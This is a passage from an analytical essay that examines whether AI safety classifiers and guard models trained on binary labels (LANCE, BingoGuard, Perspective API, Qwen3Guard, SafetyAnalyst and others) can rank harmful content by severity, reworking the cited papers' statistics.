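It could make the violence score depend on the other categories, since it uses all 14 scores together. A text that annotators often flag for violence, drugs and financial crime might get a different violence score from one they flag for violence alone. But Ji and colleagues observed that more flags don't necessarily make a pair more unsafe.

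The features that the text decoder rebuilds may well distinguish a slap from a shooting, and storing some of that difference in *d* could reduce the decoder's error. But, as in LEVI, neither the decoder nor the fit to the labels determines which of two unsafe texts should score higher. LANCE can also store the difference in *z*, where it doesn't interfere with the fit to the labels.

The mathematics of LANCE does not guarantee that it disentangles meaning from risk, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. They assume that *z* and *d* are independent for a given text, so the random variation in one does not help predict the random variation in the other. Across texts, the two can still be closely related, because both networks read the same features. Nothing in the loss stops *z* from containing information about risk or *d* from containing information about the topic.

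Severity could more plausibly enter the score through *p*. If annotators flag shootings slightly more consistently than slaps, as they would under the threshold model, shootings will score slightly higher. But an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels would learn the same difference, so it wouldn't be a benefit of label enhancement.

### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues tested LANCE on 500 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails evaluation set, chosen to cover all 14 categories. The answers came from "abliterated" versions of three open chatbots, altered to remove their tendency to refuse. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for safety, helpfulness and naturalness.

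On the altered Llama 3 model, LANCE raised the safety score from 4.57 to 9.23 and the helpfulness score from 5.59 to 7.89. The official Llama 3, which has safety training, scored slightly higher for safety (9.55) but only 3.41 for helpfulness, because it refused so often. This is good evidence that rewriting prompts can avoid unhelpful refusals. The result for the altered Qwen2.5 model is less informative, because the model already scored 9.74 for safety without LANCE and reached 9.88 with it.

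To find out which parts of LANCE mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them in an ablation study on Llama 3:

| Version | Safety | Helpfulness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 4.57 | 5.59 | 7.04 |
| Rewriting without risk scores | 8.64 | 7.69 | 8.37 |
| Full LANCE | 9.23 | 7.89 | 8.69 |

Rewriting alone accounts for 87% of the improvement in safety. The risk scores add the remaining 0.59 points, which is probably a real effect. Even if the safety scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 3, this difference would be about three standard errors with 500 prompts in each group.

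However, we can't tell why the risk scores helped. The version without them relied on the small rewriting model to identify what was wrong with a prompt. Full LANCE instead used a detector trained on a large safety dataset. The detector also named the category of harm and determined when to stop. Any of these changes could have made the answers safer, even if the words "Minor", "Mild" and "Critical" had no effect.

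Zhang and colleagues did not compare LANCE with a plain classifier. They could train RoBERTa on the same labels to output a probability for each category, then use those probabilities in the same rewriting templates. In the simplified case with a ratio of 8, cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 87.5% would produce the same instructions as LANCE. If LANCE did better than this classifier, its extra components would be adding something useful. A second control could use LANCE's detector but write "Mild" in every instruction, to test whether the grades matter.

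Zhang and colleagues also tested the risk scores without rewriting, on XSTest, a dataset that checks for needless refusals by mixing harmful prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. With a cut-off of 0.3, LANCE flagged 21.67% of the safe prompts and 96.38% of the harmful ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 lowered these figures to 13.71% and 92.58%, and raising it to 0.7 lowered them to 8.81% and 90.64%.

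By subtracting these percentages, we can see how the scores are distributed:

| Risk score | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 78.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 or more | 8.8% | 90.6% |

Safe prompts were more than twice as likely as harmful ones to score between 0.3 and 0.7, where we might expect mostly mild harms if the scores measured severity. These middle scores seem to reflect doubt about whether a prompt is harmful, which isn't surprising for prompts written to confuse a detector. About nine in ten harmful prompts scored at least 0.7, so most differences in severity would have to show up above that point. They may, but counting prompts above a cut-off can't show whether the worst ones score highest.

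The first experiment tests whether LANCE improves a chatbot's answers, and the second, XSTest, tests whether it can separate safe prompts from harmful ones. Neither compares the scores with graded judgments of harm.

Ding and colleagues' benchmark includes some responses from BeaverTails, and people checked the severity tier of each item. Running LANCE and a plain classifier on this benchmark would show whether label enhancement brings scores closer to human judgments of severity, provided that neither was trained on its items.

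### A useful guide that isn't a measure

Zhang and colleagues can fairly reply to much of this that a guide for rewriting doesn't need to measure severity. LANCE has to change a prompt enough to get a safe answer without losing what the user wanted. A prompt that annotators would flag only half the time may need just a small change to become acceptable, while one they would always flag probably needs a larger one. The probability of a flag is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much a prompt needs to change, and Zhang and colleagues describe gentle edits to borderline questions as one of LANCE's main advantages.

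Shen and colleagues criticise methods that are often good at spotting images unlike those in the training data, even though their uncertainty estimates have no clear statistical meaning. A score can be useful in practice without measuring what its name suggests, so a rise in safety from 8.64 to 9.23 doesn't show that LANCE's score measures severity.

Probability is also a poor guide to rewriting when an unlikely harm would be very serious. Suppose someone asks which deadly mushrooms are easiest to mistake for edible ones. Most people who ask this want to avoid poisoning themselves, but a few may want to poison someone else. If annotators flagged 30% of similar exchanges, a ratio of 8 would give a score of 0.34 and a "Minor" edit. If they flagged 90% of exchanges in which the user asks for an obscene limerick about a colleague, the score would be 0.82, and LANCE would call for a "Critical"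 rewrite.

Those instructions may even be right, since a heavy edit could ruin a useful answer about mushrooms. But deciding that requires weighing a possible poisoning against a less useful answer, and the score doesn't measure how bad a poisoning would be. The reply therefore supports LANCE's use of the score for editing better than it supports the paper's claim to distinguish "critical threats and minor sensitivities".

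### Degrees that become labels again

*Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that uses inferred degrees without needing them to measure severity. The method is meant to find every category of harm in a text when the training data names only one. In the paper's example, a user hates a neighbour and wants to hurt him without getting caught. This involves violence, physical harm and deception, but a dataset with one label per text would record only the most obvious of these.

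The paper introduces three datasets with 15 categories, one of which means none of the others applies. For each of 88,762 training texts, annotators marked the single category that stood out most. For the validation and test texts, ten annotators marked every category that applied, and a majority vote decided the labels.

LEPL-MLL first uses label enhancement to give each training text a soft score for every category, with similar scores for similar texts. It then turns the scores into binary labels, called pseudo-labels because no annotator supplied them. For example, if 10% of the validation texts involve a privacy violation, the 10% of training texts with the highest privacy scores get a 1 for that category and the rest get a 0. Finally, it trains a classifier on these pseudo-labels, aided by a network that models which categories tend to occur together.

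The scores only have to put the right texts above the cut-off. Two texts with privacy scores of 0.6 and 0.95 both get a 1 if they are in the top 10%, so LEPL-MLL discards any information in the difference between their scores.

Kou and Chen's team measured mean average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks correct matches between texts and categories above incorrect ones. With RoBERTa, LEPL-MLL scored 0.503 on their dataset of user questions, compared with 0.445 for the earlier soft-label method by Cheng, Wu and colleagues. Across three datasets and three underlying models, LEPL-MLL scored highest in eight of nine comparisons. Label enhancement alone raised the score on user questions from 0.437 to 0.463, and the later steps added the rest of the gain.

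The later steps also used information that the single training labels don't contain. They took the frequency of each category, and which categories occur together, from the fully labelled validation texts. Some of the improvement therefore comes from asking annotators more questions about fewer texts.

The paper also has a theorem, which states that training on pseudo-labels gives an expected error no higher than training on the single labels and treating every unmarked category as absent. It builds on Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Pseudo-Label for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning*. They define an unreliability degree ξ, the highest probability that a pseudo-label is wrong for any text and category. They then calculate a number of training examples that is enough to keep the error below a chosen level. Apart from a slowly changing factor, that number is proportional to

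$$\frac{1}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\xi}}$$

Lowering ξ from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces it to roughly 30% of its previous value. Kou and Chen's team assume that their pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as treating unmarked categories as absent, and conclude that the error is at least as low.

The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, but doesn't quite follow from it. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. If 10,000 examples are sufficient for one method and 34,000 for another, the second method could still make fewer errors when both have 5,000. The comparison is even harder for a category that applies to a text but never stands out most. If annotators always choose another category over it, ξ for the single labels is 1 and the formula gives no finite number, so there is no guarantee to compare with.

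The theorem measures error as Hamming risk, the share of yes-or-no decisions about categories that a classifier gets wrong. The true labels are also binary, so the theorem doesn't involve severity. A classifier with zero Hamming risk would identify every category correctly but could still give a spiteful joke and a death threat the same labels.

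## Do scores learned from binary labels rank content by severity?

Zhang and colleagues did not compare LANCE's scores with graded human judgments, but a competition tested other models in a similar way. In the winter of 2021–22, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, asked teams to predict which of two comments people would find more toxic. More than 2,000 teams took part. Jigsaw supplied no severity scores for training, so the teams had to train their models on other data, including an older collection of comments with yes-or-no labels.

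### Choosing the worse comment

The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. People find it hard to say whether a single comment is toxic, and each person may have their own bar. Jigsaw used pairs because choosing the worse of two comments is much easier, according to the competition's own text, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. Expert raters compared the pairs, each following their own idea of toxicity. Teams scored about 14,000 comments, and Jigsaw counted how often the higher score went to the comment that a rater had judged worse. Random scores would agree with the raters 50% of the time.

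This tests only the order of the scores, not the distances between them.

Das, Saha and Das (2022), in *Which one is more toxic?*, report that the winning team agreed with the raters 81.39% of the time. Their own entry scored 79.84% and came 145th out of 2,301. They also compared several sources of training data, and the table gives the results for BERT, a language model they trained on each source in turn.

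| Training data | Size | Labels | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Wikipedia comments | 230,000 | Six yes-or-no categories | 78.79% |
| Ruddit (Reddit comments) | 16,000 | Graded scores from human comparisons | 78.41% |
| Jigsaw's "unintended bias" data | 2 million | Share of raters who chose each category | 77.70% |
| Tweets, first collection | 24,000 | Votes for hate speech, offensive or neither | 76.64% |
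| Tweets, second collection | 80,000 | Three ordered classes | 75.67% |

Das and colleagues trained six models with the Wikipedia labels and with Ruddit's graded scores, and all six did better with the Wikipedia labels. The best single model, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had already trained to detect hate speech, reached 80.16% with the Wikipedia labels and 79.47% with Ruddit's scores.

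That doesn't show that yes-or-no labels are better than grades, because the Wikipedia collection is about 14 times as large as Ruddit and its comments come from the same site as the test. *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022), by a member of the team that finished 40th, gives a more useful comparison. Adding Ruddit to a mix of older toxicity datasets raised a simple word-based model's agreement with Jigsaw's practice pairs from 65.1% to 67.8%, but barely changed the result for DeBERTa, a stronger language model (70.12% to 70.13%). Ruddit was probably a small part of the mix, but the graded scores seem to have added very little to what DeBERTa could learn from the older labels.

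Perfect agreement was impossible because several raters often judged the same pair and didn't always choose the same comment. Jigsaw notes that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic. If three raters judged every pair and split two to one on half of the pairs, even the best possible scores would agree with only 83% of their choices. Das and colleagues don't report the actual maximum. Their entry finished only 1.55 percentage points behind the winner's, which may mean that the leading teams were close to the maximum or that they all had much the same data.

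Das and colleagues examined the 100 practice pairs on which their best model most strongly contradicted the raters. They attributed 68 of the disagreements to rater error and three to model error, and judged the other 29 pairs to be ties. In one pair, the raters had rated a complaint about vandalism as more toxic than a string of obscenities and slurs, presumably by mistake. However, these 100 pairs make up less than 1% of the model's disagreements with the raters on the practice data. Rater mistakes are also most likely to occur where a good model is most confident, so the other disagreements may have different causes.

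### Where the order came from

The competition does not clearly show that models can learn severity from binary labels, because each comment in the older Wikipedia data has six yes-or-no labels, and one of them is "severe toxic". Annotators who used that label had already judged severity.

Das and colleagues then added more severity information by hand. They gave each category a weight and added up the weights of all the labels on a comment:

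| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severe toxic | 12 |
| Identity hate | 9 |
| Threat | 8 |
| Insult | 6 |
| Obscene | 5 |
| Toxic | 4 |

A comment labeled only "toxic" scores 4, and one labeled "toxic" and "insult" scores 10. Adding "obscene" and "severe toxic" raises the score to 27. The 64 possible combinations of labels give 37 different scores, while a single safe/unsafe label would give two. The models learned to predict these scores, so the order was already in the training data.

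Other people might have chosen different weights. With these weights, a calmly worded death threat labeled "toxic" and "threat" scores 12, less than the 15 for an obscene insult. Adding the weights together also assumes that a comment becomes worse with every label, an assumption Ji and colleagues rejected for the BeaverTails categories.

The winning team used severity judgments more directly. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Winning Kaggle’s Jigsaw Toxicity Challenge* reproduces code that gives each category a whole-number weight from 0 to 4. The code uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, to search for the weights that agree most often with the raters' choices on Jigsaw's roughly 30,000 practice pairs. Das and colleagues instead describe the algorithm as a way of weighting the winner's 15 models, but human judgments of severity would have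 guided those weights too.

Jigsaw provided no severity scores, but the teams had severity comparisons. They had only six weights to estimate, so they could do it well from 30,000 pairs even if many of the raters' choices were noisy.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes a rating form, used in earlier research, that offered four answers: very toxic, toxic, unsure and not toxic. If the annotators of the Wikipedia comments had a similar form, the yes-or-no labels were simplified from graded answers.

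Someone had also supplied an order for the other datasets in the comparison. For the first collection of tweets, Das and colleagues counted each "hate speech" vote as 3, each "offensive" vote as 2 and each "neither" vote as 1, then averaged them. The labels in the second collection were already on a scale from 0 to 2. For the "unintended bias" data, they again used category weights. So none of the five results comes from a model that learned only from a label such as safe or unsafe.

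### How far one label could go

Das and colleagues did not test a model trained on the "toxic" label alone, but we can work out how well such a model might do. Suppose a model perfectly separates toxic comments from harmless ones but gives every toxic comment the same score. Suppose also that raters always choose the toxic comment when a pair contains one of each. If *m* is the share of these mixed pairs, and the model guesses on all other pairs, then

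$$\text{agreement}=m+\frac{1-m}{2}=\frac{1+m}{2}$$

If *m* were 60%, the model would agree with the raters 80% of the time, even though it couldn't distinguish an insult from a death threat. If *m* were 20%, it would agree with them only 60% of the time.

Das and colleagues don't report the share of mixed pairs. They describe the practice pairs as pairs of toxic posts, but their examples include an editor's request that someone stop disruptive editing, which few people would call toxic. Jigsaw wanted the comments to range "from innocuous to outrageous", so a fair number of pairs were probably mixed. The models almost certainly ranked some pairs of toxic comments correctly too, since their training scores distinguished between toxic comments. But we can't tell from the 81.39% agreement over all pairs how often they were right when both comments were toxic.

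A wide range makes ranking easier even without a sharp line between toxic and harmless. Suppose a model's score for each comment is the comment's severity plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Thurstone's formula then gives the chance that the model correctly orders two comments whose severities differ by *g*:

$$P(\text{correct order})=\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The model is right 98% of the time when the gap is 3, 76% when it is 1 and 64% when it is 0.5. Its agreement with human raters therefore depends heavily on which pairs the raters saw.

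The competition's results varied in this way. Das and colleagues' best single model agreed with the raters on 80.16% of the test pairs but only 61.53% of the practice pairs. The entrant who finished 40th reached about 70% agreement on the practice pairs and found that changes that improved this figure often lowered the score on the public leaderboard, which used 5% of the test data. When Jigsaw revealed the full results, most of the top 50 teams rose by more than 1,000 places. The practice pairs may have had smaller gaps in severity or more disagreement between raters, but which of these is true is not clear from the sources.

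Very simple models did well, which suggests that many pairs were easy to rank. Das and colleagues trained one that counted word fragments of three to five characters and gave each a weight. With the Wikipedia labels, it reached 78.57%, only 1.59 points below the best single language model. A list of swearwords and slurs would presumably rank many of the same pairs correctly.

That approach fails when harmful content is polite. In one of its few clear mistakes among the 100 pairs, the language model scored a crude retort as more toxic than a calmly worded comment that portrayed Muslims as wife-beaters and bombers. The raters judged the comment about Muslims more toxic. On a site where the worst abuse usually includes swearing, a model can make this mistake and still agree with raters on most pairs.

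### Confidence on graded answers

Guard models usually have a harder task than the competition's entrants, because an answer can explain how to do something dangerous without using rude words. *BingoGuard* tests guard models on 988 answers to harmful questions. The researchers produced answers at each of four levels of harm, and people checked every answer against a rubric for its topic.

The rubrics are based on seven considerations, including whether an answer discusses, instructs or endorses, whether it affects one person or a group, and whether it includes a warning. For invasion of privacy, level 1 is discussion, level 2 is general instruction, level 3 is detailed instruction, and level 4 is instruction that someone could act on immediately. The target also changes from an individual at level 3 to a group at level 4.

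Annotators agreed moderately well on these levels. Six people labelled 200 of the answers, with at least three per answer, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. This is far above the 0.19 for cyberbullying severity in Bisharat and colleagues' data, although the two studies used different levels and material.

*BingoGuard* examines the probability that guard models gave to the word "unsafe". For two models trained on binary labels, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily with severity level. LlamaGuard3's average was above 0.9 at every level. The paper concludes that the probability is only weakly correlated with severity, and suggests that this is because the training rewards only a correct "safe" or "unsafe".

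The averages are out of order, which is more serious than the fact that they are high. A model that gave the four levels probabilities of 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 would still rank them perfectly.

But the averages probably cover only the answers that each model flagged, which would leave out most of the mild ones. LlamaGuard3 called only 10.2% of the level 1 answers unsafe. For its average probability over all of them to be above 0.9, at least 80% would need a probability above 0.5, and the model would have called those unsafe. The level 1 average would then include only the few answers to which LlamaGuard3 gave the highest probabilities, so it's not surprising that it was high.

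The share of answers that each model flagged gives a different picture:

| Guard model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |

All four models flag far more answers at level 2 than at level 1, and more again at level 3, so their verdicts are clearly related to severity. But the share flagged hardly changes between levels 3 and 4, and for LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard it falls slightly. This resembles saturation in the threshold model.

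Saturation may not be the whole explanation, because LlamaGuard3 stops improving at about 77%, well short of 100%. The researchers suspect that WildGuard's training data consists mostly of what they would call level 3 and 4 content. A model that has seen few mild examples may learn what typical harmful answers look like and flag answers that resemble them. It could then give an unusual but very dangerous answer a lower score than a typical harmful one.

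*BingoGuard* also reports how often the models ranked several answers to the same question correctly. The test has 279 questions with more than one answer:

| Guard model | Questions with answers in the wrong order | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 56 | 20% |
| MD-Judge | 70 | 25% |
| BingoGuard | 80 | 29% |

This is better than "weakly correlated" might suggest. Random probabilities would put two answers in the wrong order half the time, and three answers five times out of six, so they would misorder the answers to at least 140 of the 279 questions. If every question had exactly two answers, LlamaGuard3's agreement would be 80%, about the same as the best entries in Jigsaw's competition. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels.

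On the other hand, this should be one of the easier tests of ranking, because the answers share a question and a topic and were meant to differ in severity. If each question had two answers, a moderator who used MD-Judge's confidence to decide which was worse would be wrong about one time in four.

The text of the answers contains more information about severity than these probabilities do. The BingoGuard model, which learned from 2,600 answers with severity levels as well as from binary labels, can also name a level directly. On that task it had an average F1 score of 78.4 out of 100, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples, though BingoGuard had an advantage because its training answers came from the same process as the test answers. When the researchers used its "unsafe" probability instead, BingoGuard misordered more questions than LlamaGuard3, so learning to name severity levels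 did not make that probability a good measure of severity.

### Why the two results differ

The results of the Jigsaw competition and *BingoGuard* are fairly easy to reconcile, because the two covered different ranges of severity. Jigsaw's comments ranged from polite to vile, while the graded answers in *BingoGuard* were all harmful to some degree. Guard models do well on answers close to the line between safe and unsafe, at levels 1 to 3, and poorly at higher levels. If Jigsaw had asked raters to compare only comments from the worst few per cent, the winning score might have been much lower.

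Such comments are a small part of most collections, so we can learn little about them from overall results. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments and "extremely toxic" for only 1%. About one in 10,000 random pairs from this collection would contain two extremely toxic comments. A model could get all of those pairs wrong without any visible effect on its overall agreement.

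The studies also handle comparisons between kinds of harm differently. Jigsaw's raters compared any two comments, such as a threat and an insult, and the teams chose weights to match the raters' judgments. *BingoGuard* has a separate rubric for each topic and doesn't establish that a level 4 answer about profanity is worse than a level 2 answer about weapons, yet its averages for each level combine all 11 topics.

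Combining topics can hide a correct order. Suppose a guard model gives these probabilities:

| Topic | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Profanity | 0.920 | 0.960 |

The model ranks the levels correctly within both topics. But if three-quarters of the level 2 answers are about weapons and three-quarters of the level 4 answers are about profanity, the average score falls from 0.973 at level 2 to 0.969 at level 4. This could partly explain why the averages in *BingoGuard* are out of order. Comparing answers to the same question avoids the problem, and the models did fairly well on that comparison.

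Jigsaw's data could be used to test whether binary labels alone are enough to rank toxic comments by severity. Researchers could train a model on only the "toxic" label, with no category weights, and measure its agreement with human rankings on pairs where both comments are clearly toxic. Agreement near 50%, or chance, would mean that the order in the competition came from the extra labels and weights, while agreement near the human ceiling would mean that a model could learn the order from the comments' wording and the binary label.

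### What a Perspective score means

The best-known score of this type comes from Jigsaw's Perspective API, which rates a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day.

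Google's toxicity score is not meant to measure severity. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) summarises the official explanation: a score of 0.7 indicates that seven out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic, which makes the score a predicted yes-rate. Google's technical definition instead describes the probability as a "level of confidence in the attribute label". The two meanings agree only if the model is well calibrated and learned from individual votes, because majority labels make models overconfident.

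Users who want to judge severity can also use Perspective's separate score for "severe toxicity". This score is also a probability, so 0.6 doesn't mean that a comment is 60% of the way to the worst possible abuse. But it gives users a second cut-off, and a comment that scores high for toxicity and low for severe toxicity is probably milder than one that scores high for both.

Researchers disagree about whether even the probability is reliable. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced a widely used test of how often language models produce toxic text, treats the score as a meaningful probability because Jigsaw calibrated it with isotonic regression. This method adjusts scores to match observed frequencies without changing their order. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real discussion. In their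 view, the score does not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is or how much annotators agree.

The share of toxic comments makes a large difference. In the older Wikipedia data, about 10% of the training comments are toxic, according to *Toxic Comments Hunter* (2022). Suppose a score of 0.7 is correct for a collection that is half toxic, and that toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those on Wikipedia. The odds of 7 to 3 then have to be multiplied by 1/9, the ratio of toxic to harmless comments:

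$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 0.26$$

These odds correspond to a probability of about 21%, so about one in five comments that score 0.7 could have a toxic label, not seven in ten. The correction changes every score but keeps them in the same order, so Perspective could still rank comments correctly. But anyone who sets a cut-off at 0.7 because they expect a clear majority of comments with that score to have a toxic label would be misled.

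There is also evidence that the ranking becomes unreliable among mild comments. In a study listed in the AI Incident Database, people judged how civil three American news programmes were. They saw clear differences between the programmes, but Perspective's scores didn't reliably distinguish the levels of civility and were noisy for anything from civil to borderline. This was a demanding test because incivility is subtler than toxicity. The threshold model would still predict this result, since yes-rates also flatten below the cut-off.

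Content that is harmful without sounding rude causes more serious errors. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise, and that it labels replies that oppose hatred as hateful. More precise calibration wouldn't correct this, because it would leave the comments in the same wrong order.

The scores have also changed over time, as Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers later rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. Some retraining was reasonable, because slurs and coded language change, but toxicity scores of 0.6 in two studies from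 different years may not be comparable.

Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers won't be able to score new texts with it. But Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still collect severity ratings for some of these texts and check how well the scores rank them.

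## What must be added to binary labels to obtain severity?

A model trained on safe/unsafe labels can learn to separate harmful texts from harmless ones, but it tends to give the worst texts similar scores. To rank those texts, researchers need graded judgments of harm from another source. The cheapest source is disagreement between classifiers. A language model that follows a scoring guide adds more information about severity, and human annotators add the most.

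Ding and colleagues compared several kinds of training data while developing FlexGuard, a guard model that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. These are the results for chatbot answers on their graded benchmark, under its strict, moderate and loose settings:

| Training targets | Average F1 | F1 under the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Random soft targets based on those labels | 58.5 | 46.7 |
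| Scores from a language model with a rubric | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| The same scores, adjusted to fit the labels | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| Full FlexGuard, with further training | 80.3 | 75.8 |

The random soft targets contain no new judgments. A computer drew a number for each text from a distribution averaging 20 for safe texts and 80 for unsafe ones, so an insult could get 90 and a bomb recipe 70 by chance. Training on these numbers worked less well than training on the plain labels, while training on scores from a language model with a rubric (a written scoring guide) worked much better. The improvement therefore came from the added judgments, not the finer scale. Ding and colleagues didn't test label enhancement, which bases its degrees on what a text resembles rather than on chance.

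### Several classifiers, several cut-offs

Qwen3Guard's developers had few examples of "controversial" texts, so they used texts on which a stricter and a looser classifier disagreed as further examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they trained both classifiers on half of their data, with a different mix of safe and unsafe examples for each, and had them judge the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, which let them label all the data without having a classifier judge texts it had trained on. Finally, they used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to reduce errors in the labels.

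The report states that doubling the share of safe examples makes a classifier more permissive, but then describes the stricter classifier as the one with extra safe examples. The second statement is probably the mistake. The inconsistency doesn't affect which texts are labelled controversial, because that depends only on whether the classifiers disagree.

Both classifiers learned from the same labels, so this method adds no new judgments, but the second cut-off it adds is still useful. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode that treats controversial texts as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe. On the Aegis prompt benchmark, the 8B model's F1 score was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another prompt benchmark, it was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Aegis's labels evidently follow a stricter standard than ToxicChat's.

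Ding and colleagues tested both modes on texts with known severity tiers. Among prompts, the harmful ones classed as controversial tended to be milder. The F1 scores and the number of prompts in each tier imply that at most about 36% of them were high or extreme in severity, compared with 50% of all harmful prompts in the benchmark.

For answers, the loose mode, which counts controversial answers as safe, had a higher F1 than the strict mode even when any degree of harm counted as unsafe. Moving flagged answers to "safe" raises F1 only if the harmful share of those answers is below half the original F1, which was 69%. So fewer than 35% of the controversial answers contained any harm, and "controversial" mostly meant that the classifiers disagreed about a harmless answer.

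*SafeAtlas-VL* uses three existing guard models to grade requests and answers about images. One model has three possible verdicts and the others have two, which gives 12 combinations. The researchers sorted these into five levels by how often items with each combination were unsafe in two already labeled datasets. The levels range from "safe core", where all three verdicts are "safe", to "unsafe core", where all three are "unsafe". They therefore measure how likely an item is to be unsafe. All three models can label an obvious insult unsafe as easily as a bomb recipe, so both may end up in the unsafe core.

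People who compared pairs of items broadly agreed with this order. They judged the item from the higher level riskier in 61.8% of pairs from adjacent levels and in 80.2% of pairs that were further apart. But many of the more distant pairs contrast a probably safe item with a probably unsafe one, so the 80.2% figure is weak evidence about the order of harmful items.

*SafeAtlas-VL* also compares ways of training on these levels. Ordinary five-way training treats the levels as unrelated classes, so it penalizes predicting level 1 for a level 5 item as much as predicting level 4. Ordinal training trains the model to estimate the probability that an item exceeds each of the four boundaries between levels. The "soft" version also spreads each target over neighbouring levels in a bell curve. With a width of 1, for example, the target for a level 3 item would be about 40% level 3, 24% each for levels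 2 and 4, and 5% each for levels 1 and 5.

Replacing binary labels with five levels brought the largest gain, and soft ordinal training did best at all three model sizes. These results come from 11 tasks that measured how well the models detected unsafe content. They are good evidence that graded targets help a model detect harm, but not that they help it rank harms by severity.

In a separate check against graded human judgments, the trained model chose the same level as people 59.8% of the time. The dataset's original labels, which for images came from two other models, matched people 52.5% of the time. Training on 1.5 million examples seems to have averaged out some of the errors in the labels.

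### Judgments from language models

Language models are trained on a lot of text about crime, injury and abuse, so they can rank harms by severity, which yes-or-no safety labels don't do. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to write policies of varying strictness. Their system, CSRM, scores how well an answer complies with a given policy, and developers can use the scores to train chatbots.

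For each category of harm, a language model lists common types of violation and repeatedly picks the most severe one left. Another prompt then turns this ranking into a series of policies. The most lenient policy forbids only the worst type, the next forbids the two worst, and so on. CSRM learns to give the same real conversation a lower safety score under the stricter of two of these policies.

The rewritten policies were not always stricter when they should have been, so Jiang and colleagues kept a pair of policies only if they could be statistically confident that the stricter one flagged more than 95% of the conversations flagged under the lenient one. They manually checked 100 of the pairs they kept and found 85% agreement with the intended order.

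They argue that this filter keeps mistakes in the original severity ranking out of the training data. It does remove mistakes about which policy is stricter, but not mistakes about which harm is more severe. Suppose the language model wrongly ranked insults above death threats. The lenient policy would forbid only insults, and the stricter one would forbid both. The stricter policy would still catch everything the lenient one catches, so the pair would pass the filter.

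The ordered policies seem to help anyway. On pairs of answers where people had chosen the safer one, CSRM picked the same answer 66.1% of the time when trained without these policies and 76.6% when trained with them. CSRM's training data included other pairs from the same dataset, which probably made the test easier.

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, use a language model to list the consequences of answering a request. The model names the people and institutions that might be affected, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It also rates each effect's likelihood, its immediacy and its extent, which can be minor, significant, substantial or major. The harm score adds up the effects:

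$$H=\sum_{\text{effects}} w_{\text{action}}\times w_{\text{likelihood}}\times w_{\text{extent}}\times w_{\text{immediacy}}$$

Benefits lower the total. Li and colleagues fitted the formula's 28 adjustable weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts with yes-or-no labels. SafetyAnalyst then averaged an F1 score of 81.2 on public benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best other guard model tested on all the benchmarks.

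Fitting the weights to binary labels gave minor effects a weight close to zero and gave significant, substantial and major effects the same weight. The paper defines a significant effect as reversible with effort and a major one as irreversible and catastrophic. Two treatable injuries therefore score twice as high as one death, all else being equal. The language model had rated the extent of each effect, but distinguishing between the upper levels of that scale did not improve the fit to the labels.

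The score could work without severity because harmful prompts have more bad effects. Multiplying the paper's averages gives roughly 210 harmful effects for a harmful prompt and 90 for a benign one, so a plain count would separate many of them. Users can put severity back into the score by changing the weights by hand, but then they supply the severity themselves.

### Scores from a rubric

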